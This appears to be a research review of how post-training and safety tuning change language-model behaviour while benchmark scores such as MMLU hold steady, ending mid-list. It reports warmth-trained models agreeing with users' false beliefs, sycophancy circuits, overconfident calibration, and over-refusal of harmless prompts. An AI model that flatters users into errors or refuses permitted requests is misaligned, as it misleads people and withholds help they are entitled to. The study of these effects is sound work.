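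In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence of what tuning changes. They had a post-trained model answer a question. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding text, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the post-trained model had written next. Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining tokens set the tone, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts. Lin and colleagues also found that a prompt with three example answers could make some base models rival their post-trained versions.

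This method can find a small share of changed tokens even when behavior has changed a lot. It counts every token equally, and the base model always continues text that the post-trained model has already written, which makes their choices more likely to match. Suppose post-training makes a model open its reply to a harmless medical question with "Sorry". Given that opening, the base model might predict nearly every later word of the refusal, so the method would record only one or two changed tokens, although the patient gets no answer. The changes did cluster near the start of replies.

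### How a few tokens can change a math score

Small changes can also have large effects on accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after each of two versions of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. The probabilities for the next token stayed nearly the same at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL, the more restrictive version, and at more than 83% with DAPO, the freer one.

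The team then swapped tokens between the models while they solved problems from AIME 2024. SimpleRL had raised the score from about 8% to about 25%. Inserting an average of 38 of the trained model's tokens, less than 4% of the total, into each of the base model's solutions produced the same gain. Replacing 29 tokens in each of the trained model's solutions with the base model's choices erased it. The replacement tokens mostly looked sensible to a human reader, but they caused errors in the rest of the solution. DAPO had raised the score further, to about 45%, and erasing that gain took an average of 173 replacements, about 10% of the tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also traced the gains from this kind of training to a small number of critical tokens.

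An MMLU score can depend on one token per question, but an AIME solution can run to a thousand tokens or more, and a poor choice at any of them can make the final answer wrong. The claim that scores depend on pretraining is therefore much weaker for tests with long written solutions. This also helps explain why reasoning models can lose accuracy after safety tuning. Most of the tokens that reinforcement learning favored were already among the base model's top three choices, so the model could already produce the better solutions after pretraining, but it rarely did.

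When the team instead fine-tuned the same base model on example answers, the probabilities changed at many more positions, so not all post-training follows this pattern.

### Changes confined to the last layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They retrained only the final layer of a base Llama 2 model to imitate the post-trained model's outputs. This layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. They counted whatever the retrained layer could reproduce as superficial.

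It reduced toxic and unsafe responses to zero on the paper's tests, matching the fully post-trained models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only part of the way to those models' level. Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model gives true and informative answers, rose almost all the way in the smaller model but less so in the larger one.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
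|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with retrained final layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Fully post-trained | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of some pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the retrained final layer, it wrote out the steps and correctly calculated costs of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The retrained layer gave the model the layout of a good solution but did not make its arithmetic reliable.

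The safety result shows that behavior can change while the layers that retrieve facts stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues also attached their extracted changes to a model whose safety training had been undone, and recovered 88% of the original effect without lowering the model's MMLU accuracy. But the GSM8K result complicates the argument, because a change they classed as superficial raised the score by 10 to 16 points.

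### Measuring superficiality by program length

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis often disagreed because they meant different things by "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of how much information it takes to get a model to perform well. They built the definition in stages:

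1. A task T consists of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. Solving grade-school math problems is one example.
2. The complexity of the task at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. A program that solved 90% of the math problems unaided would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle both English and arithmetic.
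3. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ. The weights do not count toward its length.
4. A model is adaptable to the task, at performance δ and with a budget of b bits, if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b.

The hypothesis is then that, for many complex and useful tasks, a pretrained model can reach a high δ with a small b. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. Each program contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with code to train on them, or a small set of extra weights. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the complexity, since a shorter one might exist.

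On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. By this definition, the hypothesis is well supported for grade-school math.

A change can be superficial in this sense and still greatly affect a benchmark score. About half a kilobyte of information was enough to raise a GSM8K score by more than 40 points. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could get from the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

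Post-training's larger effect was to make good performance easier to reach. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Part of this difference may be because the developers included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training.

Raghavendra and colleagues had argued that if the hypothesis were right, a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that under this definition, the amount of information required depends on the target score, so a model may need little information to reach 72% and far more to reach 90%. They also reject the idea that only changes to the final layer count as superficial, because retraining that layer gave longer programs and lower accuracy than their other methods.

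### What post-training adds

The critics' case is strongest for reasoning. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on more and more examples, style and formatting errors mostly leveled off after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising. Accuracy followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve (not the budget b in the program-length definition). For math, the trend continued through all 7,500 training examples, and most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors.

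Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separated form from reasoning more clearly. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on eight tiny addition problems with wrong answers, which could teach it only how to lay out a solution. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, this model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts. A model fine-tuned on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions before the same reinforcement learning solved 60.7%, and one with no fine-tuning solved 35.0%. Reinforcement learning did much more than adjust tone. But the experiment used one small model and one kind of problem, so it cannot establish how much reasoning ability a large model already has before post-training.

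Post-training can also teach new facts, though apparently not very well. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after their Llama model's pretraining data ended. Some questions required a second step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news story. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on these two-step questions from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first learned multistep reasoning improved from 27% to 55%.

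The researchers could not run the experiment on Meta's own post-trained version. It kept refusing to answer questions about events after its cutoff date, so a low score would have shown little about what it could learn. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes other research in which models learned new facts slowly through fine-tuning and sometimes began to make things up. So post-training can change what a model knows, but pretraining still looks like the main source of the broad factual knowledge that MMLU tests.

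### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model may represent the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared models' internal representations with their answers in six pairs of base and post-trained models. To measure what a model represented, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's hidden states.

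In one test, the models had to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training reduced the answers' sensitivity (d′, where zero means guessing) by 0.34 on average. In another test, the models judged whether statements containing "not" were true. The probes were almost perfect for every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers.

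Post-training can evidently lower a score without removing the relevant information, or raise it without adding any. The cause can lie before the last layer. In the two models for which Laubrock had versions from each stage of post-training, the ability to judge authorship declined during supervised fine-tuning, and the decline depended on weights in the early layers.

Sycophancy is a similar case. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, selected MMLU science questions that post-trained models answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong option. From around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the user's opinion influenced the state from which the model answers, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onward. The opinion reached that state through a small set of attention heads, which are components that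 carry information from one token to another. Switching off these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on questions without a user's suggestion. Mistral and Gemma models showed the same general pattern, but more heads carried the opinion.

Standard MMLU prompts include no opinion for these heads to carry, so post-training could make the heads much stronger, and the model much more sycophantic, with little effect on its MMLU score.

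## Experiments in which behavior changed and the scores held

Several research teams have used training to change a model's behavior, then measured both that behavior and the model's benchmark scores. These experiments directly test whether a model can give users worse answers without its scores falling.

### Calibration in GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI published exam results for GPT-4 from before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. On the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI took this to mean that post-training had not changed the model's abilities much.

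OpenAI also measured calibration on a subset of MMLU. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and confidence_b is the average probability the model gave to the answers in that bin. GPT-4's probabilities were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training (an error of 0.007) and 7.4 points after it (an error of 0.074).

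Log-likelihood scoring cannot detect this kind of change. Suppose a model gives the four options in a question probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and its top choice on such questions is right 60% of the time. Training then raises its confidence in the top choice, so the same options get 86%, 10%, 2% and 2% (the squares of the original numbers, rescaled to add up to 100%). The options keep the same order, so the model's score doesn't change. But its top choice is still right only 60% of the time, so its confidence is now 26 points too high.

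The harm depends on who uses the probabilities. People who chat with a model never see them. But if a clinic has a doctor review every answer with a probability below 80%, the doctor would review too few of an overconfident model's answers.

Post-training often makes calibration worse, but not always. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimize accuracy without measuring calibration. It also cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. But *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, reports that RLHF slightly improved a LLaMA model's calibration on MMLU, reducing the mean squared error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. When applied to an instruction-tuned model instead, RLHF made calibration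 worse, while the alternative improved it. The GPT-4 result shows that calibration can change a lot while accuracy stays the same, but other models may respond differently.

### Training five models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examines whether a model that sounds friendlier also gives more wrong answers. Users would notice this more readily than a change in calibration, which is a fairly technical property.

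For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher sampled 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared online. They balanced the sample across six types of exchange, including refusals, partly so that the training would not teach models to stop refusing. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 model responses in these conversations to sound warmer. They instructed it to write like the user's closest friend, reassure the user and validate their feelings, but leave every fact unchanged. The preprint includes the full instructions.

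The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses. To check that the models had become warmer, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how much more likely each reply was to follow a phrase such as "My friend said" than one such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

They then asked the original and warm models 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). A fourth set, Disinfo, had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, without answer options. The researchers made the medical questions more conversational, for example by changing "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o judged the answers, and they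 checked its judgments against human ones.

Some versions of the questions included a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the question. Others included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
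| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| All four sets, with nothing added | 7.43 |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.24 |
| User expresses any emotion | 8.87 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so these increases are large. On average, the error rate on a question set rose by about 60% in relative terms. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion.

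Warm models made more mistakes even when the user stated no belief, and a wrong belief widened the gap by about four points. Much of the 11-point gap measured with wrong beliefs is therefore ordinary inaccuracy, and the rest reflects greater sycophancy.

Some of the errors would be easy to notice. When a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model said it was sorry the user felt that way and agreed that the Earth was flat. In a summary for the public, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) describes a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might say it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief. In one of the preprint's examples, a user asks which Scottish party leader resigned in July 2000, and the warm Mistral model begins by apologizing for an earlier mix-up and telling the user they are absolutely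 right, although the question contains no claim to agree with.

### The headline figure of 10 to 30 points

The article's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher in warm models, a much larger effect than the table shows. The article does not explain how the researchers calculated that range. No average for a whole question set reaches 10 points, and even the average for emotional users with wrong beliefs is close to the bottom of the range. The larger figures presumably come from particular models under particular conditions, since results varied widely between models and were worst when users expressed both emotion and a wrong belief.

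A figure of 30 points would greatly overstate the gap a typical user of these models would experience. The better estimates are 7.43 points for a plain question and 11.9 for a question from a sad user, both from regressions that adjust for differences between models and question sets. The article also gives the gap for plain questions as 6.8 points, which matches the simple average of the four question sets, but the difference from 7.43 is too small to affect the conclusion.

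### What happened on MMLU and GSM8K

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more easily damaged by fine-tuning. The warm models also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did. For four of the five models, a developer who checked knowledge, mathematics and safety with these three tests would have found nothing wrong.

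These results show fairly directly that an unchanged MMLU score is only weak evidence that training did no harm. All five models became less accurate, but four kept their MMLU scores, so the chance of an unchanged score despite harm was 0.8 in this small sample. Even if harmless training never changed MMLU scores, an unchanged score would be only 1.25 times as likely without harm as with it. A developer who initially thought harm was as likely as not would still have to put its probability at 44% after seeing an unchanged score. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and other kinds of harm would give other numbers.

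The medical results make it less likely that the models simply lost knowledge. MedQA and MMLU both include questions like those in medical licensing exams, yet errors rose by 8.6 points on the conversational version of MedQA while most models' MMLU scores held. A model that had lost medical knowledge should have done worse on both, although MMLU covers so many other subjects that its average could hide a loss in medicine alone.

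However, the two tests differed in several ways. On MMLU, the models chose from four options, a program extracted the answer, and the researchers used a low temperature (0.2), which makes a model stick closely to its most likely words. On MedQA, the models wrote freely at a temperature of 0.8, and another model judged the replies. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task make warm models less accurate. Running MMLU without options and with the MedQA settings would help identify them.

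### Is warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning on almost any data can have side effects, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) to sound cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral style. Depending on the conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

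This control is also evidence against another explanation, that GPT-4o introduced mistakes when it rewrote the responses. The researchers checked only a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals. But according to the preprint, they made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any mistakes from the first rewriting would probably have carried over, yet the cold models did not get worse in the same way.

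Reply length explains little of the effect. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points after adjustment for length. Telling three of the models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, though less consistently.

The cold control is good evidence that these errors came from the warm style and not from fine-tuning in general, but it does not show which part of that style was responsible. The warm responses included reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and a model might learn from the validation alone to avoid contradicting people. A friendlier tone without the validation might cause far fewer errors.

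The results also don't show how often deployed chatbots have this problem. Companies may train their models more carefully, and many users never mention being sad when they ask a factual question. On the other hand, the training data were ordinary conversations, while a companionship app might train on much more emotional ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI had already reversed an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, so at least one product has had a similar problem.

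### Training for legal and medical work

While Ibrahim and colleagues set out to change a single trait, Thede and colleagues trained models for professional work and looked for side effects, using their CapTrack tests, which cover a much wider range of behavior. They started with seven post-trained models (three Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma) with between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters. They trained copies on legal or medical data, using supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, preference optimization on 126,000 pairs of answers, or both in that order. At least half of each training set was general material, included partly to preserve the models' other abilities.

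CapTrack uses 28 existing benchmarks and divides its results into three groups. CAN covers what a model is able to do with ideal prompting, including in other languages. WILL covers its default behavior, such as the length and coverage of its answers. HOW covers the way it carries out instructions, such as using software tools or keeping to a required format.

After the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its performance on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%, while its MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores rose slightly. The multilingual tests include math problems in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and reading questions in others, including Arabic and Hindi. MMLU-Pro and IFEval are in English, so they don't measure this loss.

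Supervised fine-tuning changed the Llama and Gemma models much more than the Qwen models. The table shows some of the results after fine-tuning on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Group and capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN: knowledge and skills | Stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| WILL: attempts at incomplete requests | Stable | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| WILL: coverage of key points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
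| WILL: verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| WILL: use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| HOW: instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points, so a drop of 11.3% would take a score of 80 down to about 71. This also makes the rows hard to compare. A model can easily use half as many bullet points, but losing half of its correct answers would be a severe failure, so the table does not establish that behavior got worse by more than knowledge did.

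Preference optimization did much less damage, with an average loss of 2.7% compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning when data and settings were matched. Thede and colleagues suggest that this is because preference optimization compares the model with a frozen copy of the original throughout training, which discourages large changes. It could also reverse some of the effects of fine-tuning. Llama's coverage of key points was 14.1% below its starting level after fine-tuning but 4.8% above it after preference optimization, and its loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

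The legal and medical data do not seem to be the main cause, because when the team trained medium-sized models on general data instead, some capabilities declined less and others more. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones.

The most useful CapTrack result for judging benchmark scores may be that changes in different capabilities were only weakly correlated. Thede and colleagues calculated rank correlations between changes in every pair of capabilities, across models and training methods. The median absolute correlation was 0.21, and two thirds were below 0.3. A developer who knew only how one capability had changed could therefore usually predict little about another. An average over all the tests was not much more informative, because a model could lose a lot in one group while its average change was near zero.

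### Losses in mathematics and code

The 11.3% loss in knowledge and skills counts against the claim that post-training leaves knowledge scores unchanged, though mathematics and code accounted for most of the losses. Of the category's six benchmarks, two test mathematics, two test programming, and the other two are MMLU-Pro and a set of factual questions. On a separate measure of reasoning, Llama's score fell by 8.2% after fine-tuning. Llama also used fewer steps, and the models wrote less coherent solutions.

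Mathematics performance partly recovered when preference optimization followed fine-tuning. This suggests some of the loss was in how the models worked through problems, though the preference data included reasoning examples and could also have retaught the skill.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, found a similar difference between knowledge and other skills. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each and tested all 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 5 of 42 results on knowledge tests (12%), compared with 25 of 84 on tests of reasoning and other skills (30%).

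The worst case was the Qwen model trained on medical exam questions, whose GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. A drop this large probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than a loss of arithmetic ability. Either way, a user with a math problem would get a wrong answer, and the GSM8K score clearly showed the regression.

Calibration training shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for calibration slightly improved MMLU scores on average and left TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, but made arithmetic worse. These estimates come from only 100 questions per benchmark, and the effects varied between models.

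These experiments suggest that a steady GSM8K score is better evidence against damage from post-training than a steady MMLU score. Post-training damages recall less often than mathematics, so a developer should usually expect the MMLU score to hold, whether or not there is other damage. A math test can still miss sycophancy, as it did with the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, whose GSM8K scores held.

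### Which changes count as harm

A wrong answer to a medical question is clearly harmful, and so is a large loss of ability in a user's language. Several other changes reported in CapTrack are harder to judge. Some users might prefer shorter answers, for example, but Gemma's shorter answers also covered 18.5% less of the content in the reference answers, so some of the missing text was probably useful.

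The largest drop in the table is also one of the most ambiguous. Thede and colleagues created the incomplete requests by taking long passages that ended in a question and cutting off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. They say the model should recognize that something is missing and reply appropriately, without inventing an answer or refusing. But the score is the share of replies in which the model attempts the task instead of refusing. A model that declined because it had no question to answer could therefore lose marks for a sensible reply.

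Gemma's 54.9% drop might mean that the model became unhelpful, or it might partly reflect that the model stopped guessing. Thede and colleagues interpret the drop as a growing tendency to refuse. One would need to read the replies to tell which explanation is right, checking whether they include a request for the missing question.

A definition of regression based only on what the individual user wants would miss some changes in safety behavior. After preference optimization on legal data, the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. Most developers would call this a failure, but someone who wanted help with a dangerous request would find the model more useful.

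### What this implies for safety tuning

Neither the warmth experiment nor CapTrack trained models to be safer, so they cannot show how often safety tuning makes models worse. They do test the inference safety researchers make when they conclude from a steady MMLU score that a method preserved a model's usefulness. The warm models are a counterexample to that inference, whatever the purpose of the training. A method that leaves MMLU scores steady may still be harmless, but showing that requires other evidence.

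The results probably apply best to safety methods that fine-tune a model on rewritten answers, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models that way. For example, a method that teaches a model to decline more gently might also teach it to validate what users say. The results apply less well to refusals, because safety tuning is meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, while warmth training left them about the same. The main risk of increasing refusals is that the model also refuses harmless requests, and neither study measured that well. CapTrack's harmless requests were GSM8K problems, which are a poor test of over-refusal.

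Abro and Tahir measured over-refusal properly, although they too studied ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen on WikiQA, a factual question-answering task, then gave it the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The share it did not fully answer rose from 2.8% (7 prompts) to 15.6% (39 prompts). Its refusal rate for harmful requests also rose, from 97% to 100%, so a developer who tested only those requests would have seen an improvement.

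The damage in this case was only partly hidden, because the same model's score on TriviaQA, a knowledge test, fell by 11.8 points, which would have given some warning. The direction of the change was also hard to predict. Three Llama models that Abro and Tahir tested in the same way became less likely to refuse requests, whether harmful or harmless. Their refusal rates on harmless requests fell from about 8% to about 4%.

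A direct test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests, check that its knowledge scores held steady, and count how many harmless requests it then refused. *Any-Depth Alignment* covers part of this with its refusal counts, but a full test would also require comparing those counts with the same models' knowledge scores from before and after the training.

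## Experiments in which safety tuning lowered the scores

Four of the five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer kept their MMLU scores, but safety tuning often lowers the scores of reasoning models much more. Since early 2025, several teams have trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and then measured large drops in their mathematics and science scores, in one case to almost zero. These drops are the strongest evidence against the claim that changes in behavior hardly affect benchmark scores.

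Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trace the idea to earlier work on image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to withstand adversarial noise. They also cite a study in which RLHF made language models worse at translation and reading comprehension. They define the loss as inevitable, which is too strong given results from 2026.

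### Refusal training on s1.1-32B

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on long worked solutions. That training had made the model much better at hard problems but had undone much of its safety. On 1,000 harmful prompts, a classifier judged 16.7% of the original Qwen model's answers harmful, compared with 60.4% of s1.1-32B's.

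To restore safety, the researchers fine-tuned the model with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before each refusal is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" In the examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, the reasoning discusses the request at length before the refusal.

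| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B tuned on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B tuned on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, and the model scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. AIME has just 30 problems, so the ten-point drop after SafeChain amounts to three problems and could be noise. After DirectRefusal, the number of correct answers on MATH-500 fell from 458 to 244, which is too large a drop to be noise.

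Huang and colleagues also tuned two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, and tested them only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6% to 40.4%, and that of LIMO-32B from 49.5% to 34.9%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point and LIMO's by eight. LIMO lost those eight points without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

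The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Huang and others later repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GPQA fell by 24.7 points, almost the same as before, but MATH-500 fell by 18.2 points instead of 42.8, and AIME by only two problems. Part of the difference may be due to the later study's limit of 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, since even the untuned model solved only 26.7% of the AIME problems under that limit.

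### How refusals could damage mathematics

The refusal examples contain no mathematics, so the most likely explanation for the drop in math scores is that they teach the model to stop reasoning early. In every DirectRefusal example, the reasoning ends after one sentence, and no example shows the model that it should keep reasoning when the question is harmless. A model that also stops early on a competition problem will answer before it has worked anything out. Cobbe and colleagues' model lost most of its GSM8K score because of the same habit.

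In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to be less sycophantic. Some of the training examples had no separate reasoning section, typically because the model that wrote them had hit its length limit. According to the researchers, these examples accidentally taught gpt-oss-20b to skip its reasoning, and the model collapsed. Filtering cut the data from 14,222 examples to 12,266, so fewer than one example in seven had been enough to cause the collapse.

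*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals in the training data but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way averaged 64.1% on reasoning tests, compared with 67.6% when the refusals included reasoning. A small Qwen model averaged 42.0% instead of 44.0%. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilizes a model's reasoning, though they say the test does not isolate that cause. These losses are far smaller than the 30.9 points lost with DirectRefusal, so something else must have made that training so destructive.

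### Matching the safety data to the model

Huang and colleagues also conjectured that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway, because the model doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and SafeChain barely hurt the DeepSeek model in their experiment.

Xie and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model rewrite the reasoning and refusals in three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or included comments on the instructions, they kept the original text. The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests before safety tuning.

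| Safety data | Average after training on the original | Average after training on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal and over half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the researchers increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600. When they kept the total at 600 and replaced the originals with rewrites, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two runs on 600 original examples apparently gave different results (16.4% and 29.0%), but both trends are much larger than that gap.

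This experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of short reasoning. A reasoning model asked to put "I should not answer this question!" in its own words will probably write something longer, so the rewritten examples may also have contained more reasoning. Rewriting STAR-1, which already contained deliberate reasoning about safety policies, gained only 3.4 points.

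Lee and colleagues had the model write its own safety data. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and then trained the model on those responses without the instruction. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's harmful-response rate on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. But when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. The method of eliciting refusals was the same, so this is good evidence that the source of the data matters.

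A mismatch does not always cause a loss. Lee and colleagues measured the 1.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on each dataset, where 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. Their own data scored 1.55 and STAR-1 scored 7.35, so STAR-1 was far less predictable to the model. Yet the model averaged 64.9% before training on STAR-1 and 65.0% after.

How strongly the training changes the model seems to matter at least as much as the data. Huang and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights with a fairly high learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as high and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their experiment, DirectRefusal lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning average by only 0.2 points.

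Xie and colleagues also tried a light method of this kind. With the original DirectRefusal data, accuracy didn't fall, but safety didn't improve. With the rewritten data, safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and accuracy again didn't fall. It is strange that the same settings had no effect with one version of the data and nearly the full effect with the other, so this result needs repeating.

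### Training on answers the model writes as it learns

Even examples that a model wrote itself become less typical of it as training changes the model. On-policy methods avoid this by having the model write new answers throughout training. Han and colleagues used the idea for consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way whether or not a prompt contains something that should make no difference, such as a user's wrong opinion or a fictional story around a harmful request. Their method works as follows:

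1. Make two copies of a model, a student that will learn and a teacher that stays frozen.
2. Give the student the prompt with the distracting material, and let it write an answer.
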